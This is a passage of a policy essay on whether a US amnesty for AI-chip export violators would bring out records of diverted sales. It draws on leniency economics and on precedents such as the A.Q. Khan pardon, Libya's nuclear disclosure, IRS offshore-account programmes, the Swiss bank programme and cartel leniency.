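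The House version is somewhat stronger. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026) proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. It would require the department to pay eligible informants, whereas the Senate version only allows payment. The fine would have to exceed $1 million, but the violation could predate the law. This could give people a reason to look for records of old sales that they might otherwise throw away.

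Support for the idea seems broad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on wtfvote.us. It is unclear whether the House adopted Kean's amendment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named three other chip bills that senators expected to include in their version of the defence bill, but not this one. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing separate House and Senate texts. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the reward scheme had become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

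## When would an amnesty bring out more of the record?

A trader deciding whether to disclose has to compare two losses. If he stays silent, he may lose a great deal, but only if someone catches him. If he comes forward, he loses less but loses it for certain. Leaving aside his conscience and his attitude to risk, he should disclose when

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > cost of disclosing

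A trader's loss if caught includes fines, confiscated goods, the end of his business and whatever value he puts on avoiding years in prison. His loss from disclosing includes any penalty that remains under the amnesty, the profits he must surrender, the customers and suppliers who stop dealing with him, and retaliation by former partners. He also risks prosecution in another country over what he has admitted.

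Suppose getting caught would cost a trader $60 million and he puts the chance at 10%. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $6 million, so he would accept an amnesty that cost him $3 million in all but refuse one that cost $8 million. If he begins to think his partners may talk and raises his estimate to 40%, the expected cost of silence rises to $24 million and he would accept either offer.

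These invented numbers help explain why a smuggler has so little reason to disclose under present US policy. If disclosure only halves the penalty, he pays $30 million for certain, which is worse for him than staying silent even with a 40% risk of being caught.

Whether a trader accepts an amnesty depends on the risk he thinks he faces. A dealer in Shenzhen who never travels might put his risk of prison at 1%, so staying silent would have an expected cost of $600,000 and he would refuse almost any terms. A nervous trader in Singapore might pay well over $6 million to remove a 10% chance of prison.

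### Setting the price

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic case for rewarding people who report themselves. The state doesn't have to spend money on finding them, and they face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) explains how the scheme avoids weakening deterrence by making people who report pay slightly less than the expected penalty for silence, which in the example would be just under $6 million. Someone planning the offence expects to lose about as much either way, so the offer doesn't tempt him to commit it.

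In practice, some traders are more likely to be caught than others, and officials can't tell which. Imagine 100 traders who would each lose $60 million if caught. Twenty have a 40% chance of being caught, the other eighty have a 10% chance, and each trader knows their own risk. An amnesty that costs each trader $8 million attracts only the twenty, and investigators would have caught eight of them anyway. One that costs $3 million attracts all 100, of whom investigators would have caught 16. The cheaper offer therefore brings in 84 traders who would otherwise have escaped, while the more expensive one brings in only 12. Harsh terms mostly attract traders investigators were already close to, so they work poorly if the aim is to learn about unknown sales.

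### Partners who may talk

Kaplow and Shavell consider offenders who act alone. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, argues that group crimes such as price-fixing are different because the participants need each other, can't sue a partner who cheats, and inevitably collect evidence against each other by working together. Much the same is true of a reseller, a broker and a freight company that move servers to China.

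In Landeo and Spier's model, offenders can report each other, and each report makes the authorities more likely to catch anyone who stayed silent. The invented numbers fit this model if a trader who keeps quiet faces the 10% risk when his partner also keeps quiet and the 40% risk when his partner talks.

| Amnesty terms | If the partner stays silent | If the partner reports | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
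| $8 million for anyone | Silence costs $6 million, reporting $8 million | Silence costs $24 million, reporting $8 million | Both stay silent or both report |
| $3 million for anyone | Silence costs $6 million, reporting $3 million | Silence costs $24 million, reporting $3 million | Both report |
| $3 million for the first, $20 million for the second | Silence costs $6 million, reporting $3 million | Silence costs $24 million, reporting second $20 million | Both hurry to report first |

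With the $8 million offer, the partners are better off if both keep quiet, but that takes a lot of trust. A trader who thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that his partner will report is better off reporting.

If both partners hurry to report first and have equal chances of winning, each expects to pay $11.5 million. That is nearly twice what they would pay if both stayed silent, but neither can safely wait. Anyone planning a deal can foresee this, so an amnesty that gives the first to report a large enough advantage over the second could both bring out records and make the crime less attractive. *Ordered Leniency*, an experiment by the same researchers, gave participants this kind of choice, and they reported promptly even when the discounts were small. However, they had less to lose than smugglers do, and they did not have to betray a cousin or long-standing business partner.

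The same reasoning applies inside a company, where a warehouse manager, a salesman and an accountant may each know part of what happened. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models hospital staff deciding whether to support a colleague who has reported wrongdoing. Some sympathetic staff keep quiet because speaking up would incriminate them. An amnesty removes that risk, which lets them come forward together instead of each having to guess what the others will do. This is a reason to protect chip company employees whether or not their employer applies for amnesty.

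Leniency can also help smugglers do business. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) examines one-off deals in which one side has to deliver first. Suppose a Hong Kong buyer who is himself liable under US law pays for servers in advance. The seller could keep the money, and the buyer couldn't credibly threaten to report him, because he would be reporting himself too. A standing leniency policy can make the threat credible by reducing the buyer's own penalty if he reports. The buyer keeps the invoices and messages as what Buccirossi and Spagnolo call a "hostage", and the seller delivers, completing a sale between strangers that neither would otherwise have risked.

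A buyer's threat to report is credible when he expects to lose less by reporting than from the penalty for staying silent. The same condition makes disclosure worthwhile, so generous terms can't avoid the problem. But if the amnesty covers only sales made before its announcement, traders can't use it to enforce new deals unless they expect another amnesty later.

### When traders change their minds

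A smuggler presumably decided before the sale that the risk was worth taking, so he has little reason to confess unless something has changed since. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) includes this reasoning in a model of offshore tax evasion. Some people in the model never evade tax, some evade it whatever happens, and others evade it at first but disclose when they learn that the risk of detection is high.

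*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) reports a similar result for cartels. In its model, an authority opens reviews of some industries and, if no firm talks, has a certain chance of proving its case. Firms become willing to talk once a review opens, because they are then much more likely to pay the full fine. If the authority offers leniency only before a review, no firm in the model takes it.

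BIS stops giving credit for voluntary disclosure at about the time an investigation begins, but an amnesty could stay open longer. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) concludes that an authority should always offer some leniency before an investigation, and should keep offering it during one if the investigation is unlikely to uncover the offence without a confession. That condition fits most sales through Southeast Asia, where investigators often have the American invoice but no records from the later buyers.

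The best time to open an amnesty may be just after something has frightened traders. Brokers who dealt with Willy Sun, for example, don't know what he has told prosecutors since his guilty plea in the Super Micro case. But Motta and Polo note that leniency stops working if the authority has so few resources that it can't credibly threaten to prove a case. BIS has had a handful of export control officers in Asia, so an amnesty without more investigators might attract hardly anyone.

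### If traders expect another amnesty

Expecting an amnesty can also make people more willing to break the law. Suppose a trader could earn $5 million from an illegal sale, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing $60 million. His expected cost is $6 million, so he turns the sale down. But if he thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will announce an amnesty before anyone catches him, and that using it would cost him $3 million, his expected cost falls to $4.5 million and he makes the sale.

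Motta and Polo find this effect in their model too, since leniency lowers the expected cost of joining a cartel. They still favour leniency when the authority can't prevent cartels anyway, because it ends more of them and frees investigators for other cases. Langenmayr tested the effect on real data and found that the 2009 US disclosure programme increased offshore tax evasion.

People may not believe a government's promise never to repeat an amnesty. *Amnesty, Enforcement and Tax Policy* (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1986) asks why an amnesty that made sense once wouldn't make sense again. American states held 130 tax amnesties between 1982 and 2018, according to *Repeated Tax Amnesties* (Bagirgan, 2020). Chip traders would have particular reason to expect another amnesty, because new chips come out every year or two and the rules change even more often.

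Leonard and Zeckhauser think an amnesty should be followed by tougher enforcement, so that penalties fall for a while and then rise. This also makes disclosure more attractive. If the trader in the first example believes his risk will double to 20% after the deadline, silence has an expected cost of $12 million, and he accepts the $8 million terms he would otherwise refuse. The government would need to make the increase believable, for instance by hiring investigators before the amnesty opens.

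### Comparing the terms

Most of the choices in designing an amnesty involve a trade-off between attracting more traders and getting more from each of them.

| Term | Effect on disclosure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket pardon | Removes the danger in talking but gives no reason to talk | Traders can keep both their profits and their secrets |
| Pardon only for sales that the trader documents | Gives him a reason to list every sale | Traders who have destroyed their records may stay away |
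| First trader in each chain only | Makes partners hurry | The others have no reason to hand over their side |
| Open to everyone | Can produce both sides of a sale | Traders may wait to see what others do |
| Deadline | Makes waiting costly | A short one leaves too little time to collect records and consult lawyers in several countries |
| Surrender of profits | Keeps away traders who made a lot at little risk | Without it, smuggling still pays |
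| Loss of protection for deliberate omissions | Makes a partial account dangerous | Traders may fear punishment for honest mistakes |

Economists disagree about whether to reserve leniency for the first person to report. Spagnolo argues for giving that person the whole benefit, because this sets each participant's interests most sharply against the group's. His *Divide et Impera* goes further, proposing to pay that person out of the fines on everyone else. Chen and Rey also see a use for the restriction, but Motta and Polo found it counterproductive. In Landeo and Spier's model, a smaller discount for the second person to report is worthwhile if the first person's evidence might not be enough to convict the second.

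These economists mainly want to deter or convict offenders. The second trader to come forward is more useful to someone tracing the chips than to a prosecutor. The first may be able to prove a sale to Hong Kong without knowing where the servers went next, and only the buyer can continue the chain of custody. For tracing, a sliding scale would work better than a reward for one person. It would give the best terms to the first trader and tolerable terms to anyone who later adds a verified sale.

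Requiring traders to surrender their profits creates a more awkward problem. A trader who weighed the risks sensibly made the sale because his profit was larger than the expected penalty, so giving up the whole profit would cost him more than staying silent unless his risk has risen since. The invented Malaysian reseller made a gross profit of $8.16 million on its 136 servers. At a 10% risk of losing $60 million, its expected loss is $6 million and it would keep quiet, but at 14% the expected loss is $8.4 million and it would give up the profit.

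Full surrender still does a lot to deter traders from offending in the hope of an amnesty. The trader with the $5 million sale would have to hand over all $5 million, so the prospect of an amnesty would no longer make the sale worthwhile. As a compromise, an amnesty could let traders keep part of the profit from old sales if their records lead to chips or buyers that investigators didn't know about.

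The terms also have to be clear in advance. Spagnolo notes that very few firms applied under the first US leniency policy for cartels, adopted in 1978, which left officials a lot of discretion. The 1993 version made full protection automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation. A chip trader who can't tell what will happen to him if he discloses will probably assume the worst, and his lawyer will advise him to do so.

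### Catching a partial disclosure

A trader who applies for amnesty is tempted to confess only to the sales that investigators probably know about. A second trader's account can expose this. Suppose the reseller hands over invoices for 90 servers that it sold to the Hong Kong trading company. A month later the trading company also applies, and lists 136 servers from the same reseller. Officials now know that either the reseller left out 46 servers or the trading company invented them. They can check the trading company's payment, which matches the price of 136 servers.

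The possibility of such a comparison should affect what the reseller writes. At $60,000 profit per server, hiding 46 of them lets it keep $2.76 million that it would otherwise surrender. If a deliberate omission cancels its protection, it again faces a loss of $60 million, with its signed confession now on file. Hiding the sale is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 5%, so the reseller would have to be very sure of its buyer.

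Officials would need to take the two accounts separately and keep each one secret from the other trader. They would also need to allow for innocent differences, such as one company recording the order date and the other the delivery date, or a cancelled batch appearing in only one set of books. A period for corrections, perhaps 60 days, would let honest applicants fix such errors without giving dishonest ones a reason to withhold information at first.

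If both traders agree to leave out the same sale, comparing their accounts won't reveal it. An amnesty open to freight workers and accountants as well as owners makes such an agreement riskier, because more people could contradict the traders' accounts.

### Several governments

Like an immunity order, a US amnesty wouldn't bind prosecutors in other countries. In the Taiwanese case about B300 servers, prosecutors say 74 of the 130 servers reached mainland China, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty allegedly went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Anyone who gave Washington a full account of those shipments would be describing his conduct in several jurisdictions. Taiwanese prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants.

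Singapore has also become more active. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that it charged four companies on 1 July 2026 and that the authorities have seized S$56 million in assets. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that by mid-November it had charged five people, some with money laundering as well as fraud. An amnesty application that states who paid a trader, how much and into which account would be very useful to a prosecutor in a laundering case.

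The risk of prosecution abroad can outweigh even generous American terms. Suppose the US amnesty costs the trader $3 million, but his admissions raise the chance of a conviction in Singapore from 5% to 50%, and a conviction there would cost him $20 million. That adds $9 million to the expected cost of disclosing, for a total of $12 million, compared with $6 million for staying silent. He would refuse even if the US amnesty were free, because the added risk in Singapore alone costs more than silence.

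One remedy would be a joint amnesty. FREE Policy Brief (2016) proposes a single office where offenders could report several crimes and receive leniency for all of them. A chip sale can involve an export offence, fraud, a false customs declaration and money laundering, so such an office would be useful even within one country. Extending the amnesty to the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia would require each government to promise in writing not to prosecute, or at least not to use what the trader disclosed. Taiwan and Singapore might reasonably object that this would undermine cases they have already brought.

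Washington could instead promise to keep the disclosures from other governments. But it would then have trouble checking them, because the records that could confirm a trader's account are often in foreign banks and warehouses. If it asked Singapore for one company's transfers in March 2025, for example, the police there would know where to look.

A dealer in China may have nothing to fear from the police until he helps the Americans. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or enforcement authorities without official consent. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and face other penalties, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). A dealer who sent his invoices to BIS without permission would probably break this law, and Chinese officials have little reason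 to help the United States enforce controls they oppose.

Handing the records to a private auditor might not solve this. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) found it unclear whether the rule also covers data given to a private party for use in foreign proceedings. Companies also can't freely collect the records for their own use abroad, because China's other limits on collecting data and sending it overseas apply to internal investigations too (Chen, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025).

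But the law's final text covers organisations and individuals in China, whereas earlier drafts didn't specify a location (Global Law Office, 2021). A seller in Malaysia who keeps a copy of an invoice there can hand it over without breaking Article 36, even if the buyer in Shenzhen can't. For sales into China, an amnesty would therefore depend mostly on the foreign side's records. It would reveal much less about resales within China, where the law covers both buyer and seller.

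### The case against an amnesty

An amnesty would be unfair to companies that followed the rules. A distributor that turned down a suspicious $50 million order lost the profit, and perhaps the customer, to a competitor that asked no questions. If the competitor can now confess and keep its profit, the honest firm is worse off for having followed the rules. An amnesty that required the competitor to give up the profit would be less unfair, but the competitor would still keep the customers and market share it gained.

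Leonard and Zeckhauser add that people obey laws partly out of guilt or shame, which costs the state nothing, and that forgiving an offence can weaken those feelings. The danger may be greater for chips because the US government has changed its mind about some of them. It began considering licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, so traders could easily take an amnesty for past H200 sales as a sign that it no longer cares much about them. Limiting the amnesty to information about where chips are now, and announcing new prosecutions on the same day, might reduce that impression.

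Smuggling is also probably not the kind of offence governments usually forgive. Leonard and Zeckhauser find that amnesties are more likely when many otherwise ordinary people have broken a law, when the offence has no identifiable victim, when it isn't linked to other crimes, and when the state would struggle to punish it. Chip smuggling has no identifiable victim and is hard to punish abroad, but it often involves forged papers and lies to suppliers, and relatively few people take part. Resellers who bought diverted servers in good faith are much better candidates for amnesty, and forgiving them would probably cause little controversy.

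However, the two economists also mention an amnesty for illegal toxic waste dumps, which might let the authorities find the sites before poison reaches the groundwater. That information is valuable even if it leads to no fines or convictions. The strongest argument for a chip amnesty is also the value of the information itself, and that argument weakens as the chips age.

False confessions could do more damage to the record than silence. If confessing carries no penalty, a smuggling ring could send a junior employee to claim that he arranged everything and that the servers went to a company that no longer exists. Investigators might then close the case without finding the organiser or the real buyer. A trader could also falsely accuse a competitor. The theory offers little help with this, since Motta and Polo assume that the authority never convicts an innocent firm.

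Officials could reduce the risk by protecting a trader only for his own part in a sale, and only after bank or freight records confirm it. A junior employee who claims to have arranged a $49 million deal should be able to say who opened the account and who chose the carrier. If he can't, officials should keep looking for whoever arranged it.

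## What have amnesties revealed in other hidden trades?

In February 2004 the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology abroad. He took all the blame, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The confession may have falsely cleared the government that pardoned him, and this kind of falsehood should worry chip investigators most. The United States learned much more from its amnesties for hidden bank accounts, partly because it could check the disclosures against other records.

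### Khan's pardon

Khan had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, the step that turns natural uranium into fuel for reactors or bombs. His network supplied nuclear expertise and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used manufacturers and shippers in 13 countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, for Libya's order of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

According to PBS (2004), Khan made the broadcast in exchange for a promise that Pakistan wouldn't prosecute him. He told viewers that there was "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government. Varma (2004) reported that the pardon covered only the transfers he had confessed to, which should have given him a reason to confess everything. But Musharraf also let him keep the fortune he had made, according to The Washington Times (2004), and nobody outside Pakistan could find out what he had left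 out.

Pakistan had investigated for two months. Voice of America's *Musharraf Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) reports that Musharraf refused to share the results with any international agency or to hand Khan over to another country. Diplomats told China Daily (2004) that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had not asked to interview Khan because it knew Pakistan would refuse. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called Khan's revelations the tip of the iceberg, according to Newsline (2004).

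NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* summarises a different version, reported by The Sunday Times in 2009, in which the Pakistani government had approved and encouraged Khan's transfers. Khan declined to comment on the report. He had a motive to protect the government in 2004, when it was deciding whether to prosecute him, and a motive to blame it later. Without Pakistan's files, outsiders can't easily tell which version is true.

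### Libya's account and its gaps

Libya, one of Khan's customers, revealed far more. In December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme and invited the IAEA to verify this. It had reason to think that the programme was no longer secret. US intelligence had penetrated Khan's network, as the White House documents in SMU's *U.S. Efforts to Turn Libya and Dismantle the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Proliferation* describe.

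Libya opened its sites, handed over weapon-design documents, gave details of its payments to the network and wrote a short history of the programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) describes nearly five years of checking this account, which had large gaps.

The history left out Libya's contacts with the network before 1995. After members of the network told the agency about earlier dealings in early 2007, Libya acknowledged that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984 and that further meetings had led to a deal in 1991. It said that a UN embargo had stopped the deal and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. The agency compared this account with shipping documents and manufacturers' messages. Statements from Iranian scientists who had seen the equipment in Dubai, and received some of it, also helped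 to confirm Libya's undelivered order.

The history Libya gave also omitted a set of secret plans for nuclear facilities. Employees of a middleman mentioned efforts to buy such designs, and in December 2006 Libya let inspectors see two boxes of microfiches. The numbers on the boxes weren't consecutive, so others may be missing. The agency identified some of the engineering companies from the documents and interviewed people who had done the work in 1986. They knew the job was secret and the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they didn't know who the client was.

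Even with Libya's help, inspectors couldn't trace some supplies to their source. They established the route by which about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, reached Libya in 2000 and 2001, but not where it came from. In 2004 the Arms Control Association described a Malaysian police report in which US and British intelligence officials said that Pakistan was the source of the 2001 shipment. In 2008 the IAEA still couldn't confirm any origin, because the impurities in the gas matched nothing in its databases. Libya also named the company that had sold it some other uranium compounds, but officials in the country that the company gave as its location found that the labels were false.

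The agency graded its conclusions using terms that would also suit chip records. It called a statement "consistent" when the evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" when nothing contradicted it but too little evidence survived to confirm it. Most of Libya's account of the 1980s got the weaker grade. Libya blamed the loss of its documents on repeated reorganisations.

The suppliers' own cooperation is harder to assess. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his two sons were suspected members of the network who also had ties to the CIA. The National's *The CIA and the AQ Khan nuclear network* relays a New York Times report that the Swiss government destroyed thousands of documents about the family under American pressure. The Swiss president said this was to keep weapon plans from terrorists, but US officials told the newspaper it was to hide the CIA's role. The IAEA doesn't name the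 network members who talked to it, so how much the agency learned from the Tinners is unclear.

Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* reported in 2008 that Khan's network had other customers whose identities were still unknown. Khan could presumably have named them. An agency with only the confession from Islamabad would have known much less about even the three customers he admitted to.

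### Owners of hidden bank accounts

The American amnesties for offshore accounts began when account holders faced a threat of exposure. In 2007 an employee of the Swiss bank UBS told US authorities how the bank helped American clients evade tax. A court then let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, demand the names of UBS's American customers. The bank paid a $780 million fine and eventually named about 4,450 of the 52,000 customers that the government had asked about.

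The IRS opened its 2009 disclosure programme while the bank's customers still did not know whose names would be on the list. Account owners who came forward before the IRS found them escaped prosecution. They paid six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty on those taxes, and usually 20% of the account's highest balance. Someone who stayed silent could face penalties larger than the whole account, according to *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

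| Programme | Standard penalty on the account | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | None | 1,321 |
| 2009 | 20% | 15,000 |
| 2011 | 25% | 18,000 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 27.5%, later 50% for clients of banks publicly under investigation | About 5,000 by early 2013 |

The cheapest programme attracted the fewest people. It was open for only three months, less than half as long as the next one, but that can't explain an elevenfold difference in turnout. In 2003 the IRS was pursuing people who used foreign bank cards to spend hidden income. By 2009 it had gained access to the records of one of the world's largest private banks. IRS officials told the GAO that publicity about its court orders had done more than anything else to get people to come forward.

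More than 56,000 taxpayers came forward between 2009 and 2018 and paid a total of $11.1 billion, according to the IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Program to end Sept. 28* (2018). Disclosures fell from 18,000 in 2011 to about 600 a year, and the agency closed the programme.

In their applications, participants also named other Swiss banks, advisers and lawyers that had helped them, and the IRS used these names to start investigations in Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Israel and India. The GAO estimates that 40% of people whose penalties exceeded $1 million had held their accounts through foreign companies, trusts or similar arrangements. Some had moved their money from UBS to smaller Swiss banks in 2008, before deciding to confess.

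In 2009, though, the letter explaining all this was optional. Some applicants described the banker and the source of the money in detail, while others sent no letter. The IRS had to survey participants to fill the gaps, and it required more documents in the later programmes. A chip amnesty would work better if its organisers specified the records they want before it opens.

### Quiet disclosures

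Many owners tried to comply without paying the penalty. Some amended their old tax returns and hoped nobody would ask why, a method the IRS calls "quiet disclosure". Others began reporting their accounts as if they had just opened them.

The IRS had found several hundred quiet disclosures. The GAO searched more broadly, for people who had filed amended or late tax returns for 2003 to 2008 and had also filed amended or late reports of foreign accounts. Excluding everyone in the 2009 programme left 10,595 people. Some will have had innocent reasons, which only an IRS examination could establish. But 3,386 fitted the pattern for more than one year, and the IRS accepted that the method was reasonable.

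Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, estimated the number in another way. The number of US residents reporting foreign accounts for the first time rose from about 40,000 a year to about 90,000 in 2009. The extra 50,000 were probably responding to the crackdown, but only about 15,000 first-time reporters were in the disclosure programme. That leaves some 35,000 who came forward without admitting anything. First reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500, which suggests that most of these accounts already existed.

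People who joined the programme tended to have large accounts or accounts in Switzerland, where they ran the greatest risk. This fits the theory that costly terms mainly attract people who already expect the authorities to find them. It also made the amnesty's files a poor sample of the trade, and a study based only on them would have exaggerated Switzerland's importance.

Quiet disclosures brought in some tax but gave investigators much less information. A new account report lists the bank, but not who set up the account or which shell company used to own it.

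Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown led people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion, compared with roughly $1,000 billion that American households held offshore. Some of that offshore money was already declared, so the crackdown uncovered more than a tenth of what was hidden. Still, most of the hidden money probably stayed hidden in 2009. Langenmayr found that the 2009 programme increased offshore evasion, which is another reason not to judge it by the number of participants.

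### The programme for Swiss banks

In August 2013 the United States made an offer to the Swiss banks themselves, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice and Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Joint Statement*. A bank that suspected it had committed tax crimes for American clients had until the end of the year to ask for a promise not to prosecute it. Banks already under criminal investigation weren't eligible, and the promise didn't protect individual bankers.

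The penalty depended on when the bank had opened each undeclared account.

| Account | Bank's penalty, as a share of the account's highest value |
|---|---|
| Already open on 1 August 2008 | 20% |
| Opened between then and the end of February 2009 | 30% |
| Opened later | 50% |

Banks that had taken in clients fleeing from UBS therefore paid the most. The terms also gave each bank a reason to get its customers to confess. If a client entered the IRS programme after hearing about it from the bank, the bank could leave his account out when calculating its penalty. For an old account worth $10 million, this saved the bank $2 million, while the client would typically pay the IRS $2.75 million on top of his back taxes.

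For every American account closed since August 2008, the bank had to report the highest balance, the managers, lawyers and advisers involved, and the money that moved in and out each month. It also had to identify the banks and countries that sent or received the money, and any middleman who handled it. An independent lawyer or accountant had to verify the data at the bank's expense. The data didn't have to include the clients' names, but it had to help the US government write requests for those names under its tax treaty with Switzerland.

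This is the closest precedent for an amnesty aimed at chip resellers. A bank that closed an account in 2009 usually sent the money to another bank, just as a reseller sends servers to another reseller. The bank or reseller may not know where the money or servers ended up, but it knows who received them next. Suppose one bank reports that it sent $6 million to a second bank in May 2009. If the second bank has also joined, its report should show the $6 million coming in, and a missing entry means that one of the banks made an error or lied. If the second bank is in Singapore and hasn't joined, investigators still know which bank to ask about the money.

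Such a trail can continue when clients move their money, as it did after some left UBS. HSZH, a small Zurich bank, took on 83 accounts through two former UBS contacts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Final Swiss Bank Program Category 2 Resolution with HSZH*. HSZH's general counsel wrote in August 2008, "Why should we freely throw away a good business opportunity?" The bank later handed over internal messages that tax records alone would not have revealed.

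Its files also show that tracing can stop when assets are withdrawn as cash or gold. One American couple closed their account in 2012 by withdrawing more than 19 million Swiss francs in cash and 55 kilograms of gold bars over five visits. The bank could report the withdrawals, but no receiving bank had a matching record. A server sold for cash and taken away in a van would leave the same gap in the records.

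Eighty banks had signed agreements by January 2016 and paid more than $1.36 billion. USA Today's *U.S. slaps $1.3B in penalties on Swiss banks* reports that they held over 34,000 accounts, about 425 per bank, containing as much as $48 billion. The penalties were only around 3% of that money because many accounts were declared or qualified for a reduction. By comparison, BIS's recent penalties for voluntarily disclosed exports have mostly been about half the value of the goods.

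In 2018, well after the banks had paid, the government was using the records to follow tax evaders' money from closed Swiss accounts to banks in other countries, according to a senior official cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Addendum To Swiss Bank Program Category 2 Non-Prosecution Agreement*. He urged banks that had received such money to come forward before investigators contacted them. He didn't say how many accounts investigators had traced this way, so it is hard to judge how far they could usually follow the money.

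### What the banks left out

Even with the outside examiners, several banks missed accounts. Coutts first reported 1,337 and later had to add 311, or 19% of the corrected total. It paid another $27.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Union Bancaire Privée added 97 accounts to the 2,919 it had reported (Lawther, 2020, *Swiss private bank to pay extra $14m to US authorities*). Lombard Odier itself told the government about its omission, then added 88 accounts and paid $5.3 million more.

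The department described these as accounts that the banks knew about or should have known about, which covers both concealment and carelessness. Under the original terms, it could have prosecuted a bank for a materially incomplete disclosure. Instead, it chose to charge the banks more money and get the missing data. That is probably better for tracing, at least when a bank corrects its own mistake, because banks would be less likely to come forward if every late correction led to prosecution.

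Credit Suisse's case shows that a large omission can last for years. The bank was in too much legal trouble to join the programme and pleaded guilty separately in May 2014. But it kept hiding American clients' money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers to Hide*. Its Singapore branch held undeclared accounts with more than $2 billion between 2014 and 2023. After UBS took over the bank, staff combining the two Singapore businesses noticed suspicious accounts, froze some of them and told the department. In May 2025 a Credit Suisse company pleaded guilty, and the group agreed to pay over $510 million.

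The U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Service AG Plea Agreement* (2026) attributes the problem to weak compliance checks and says the bank failed to close some accounts whose owners wouldn't cooperate. The Singapore accounts stayed hidden despite nine years of promises to the US government. A new owner, with access to the books and little reason to protect the old management, found them within months of the merger.

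### Cartel leniency

Governments have much longer experience with leniency for price-fixing cartels. The 1993 US reform made protection automatic for the first company to report. Unlike the Swiss bank programme, it also covered employees who admitted their part and cooperated. The European Union and many other countries later introduced similar policies, as Spagnolo describes.

It is hard to tell whether such a policy works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. A rise in discoveries might mean that the authorities are getting better at finding cartels, or that companies are forming more of them. To address this problem, *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartels form and end, and tests the model on the complete set of US cartel charges over 20 years.

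For example, suppose there are 100 cartels, ten new ones form each year, and the authorities find 10% of all cartels a year. They find ten, so the total stays at 100. Then a reform doubles the detection rate to 20% and deters some companies, so only six new cartels form each year. The authorities find 20 in the first year, but as the number of cartels falls, so does the number they find, until it settles at six a year. The early jump is a sign of better detection, and a later fall below the original level is a sign of deterrence.

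Miller finds that the record after 1993 is consistent with both effects. This is better evidence than a count of applicants, but it comes from one reform in one country, and any other change in cartel enforcement around 1993 could have affected the pattern. The data also covers cartels that prosecutors charged, so it shows little about how much of the truth each confessing company told.

Later evidence is more mixed. Harrington (2012) contrasts Miller's result with a study by Brenner, who found no evidence that the EU's 1996 leniency policy had made collusion harder. Brenner's data ended in 2003, too early to show much about a major revision of the policy in 2002. Harrington also reports that leniency generally reduces the number of cartels in laboratory experiments, although in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices, possibly because only groups whose members trust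 each other a lot take the risk.

Leniency can also weaken the threat of detection that leads companies to apply for it. If officials spend most of their time on cases that applicants bring them, they may search less for cartels that nobody reports, which gives companies less reason to come forward. Companies may also learn to exploit the rules. The United States rewards a company caught in one cartel for reporting another in a different product, so a company could in principle join a minor cartel just to have something to report later.

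### Threats, checks and participants

| Case | Threat behind the offer | Who disclosed | How others could check | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's pardon | Prosecution in Pakistan | The main seller | Outsiders could not question him or see the files | Possibly the government's role and other customers |
| Libya's disclosure | US knowledge of the network | A buyer | Inspections, samples, payment records and interviews with suppliers | The origin of the uranium gas; parts of the 1980s |
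| US disclosure programmes | Names from UBS; penalties that could exceed the account | Account owners | Matching tax returns with account reports | Quiet disclosures; most offshore wealth |
| Swiss bank programme | Prosecution with evidence from other banks and clients | Intermediaries | Outside examiners; other banks' transfers | Omitted accounts; cash and gold |
| Cartel leniency | Another member may report first | The offenders themselves | Other members' documents and testimony | Cartels in which nobody talks |

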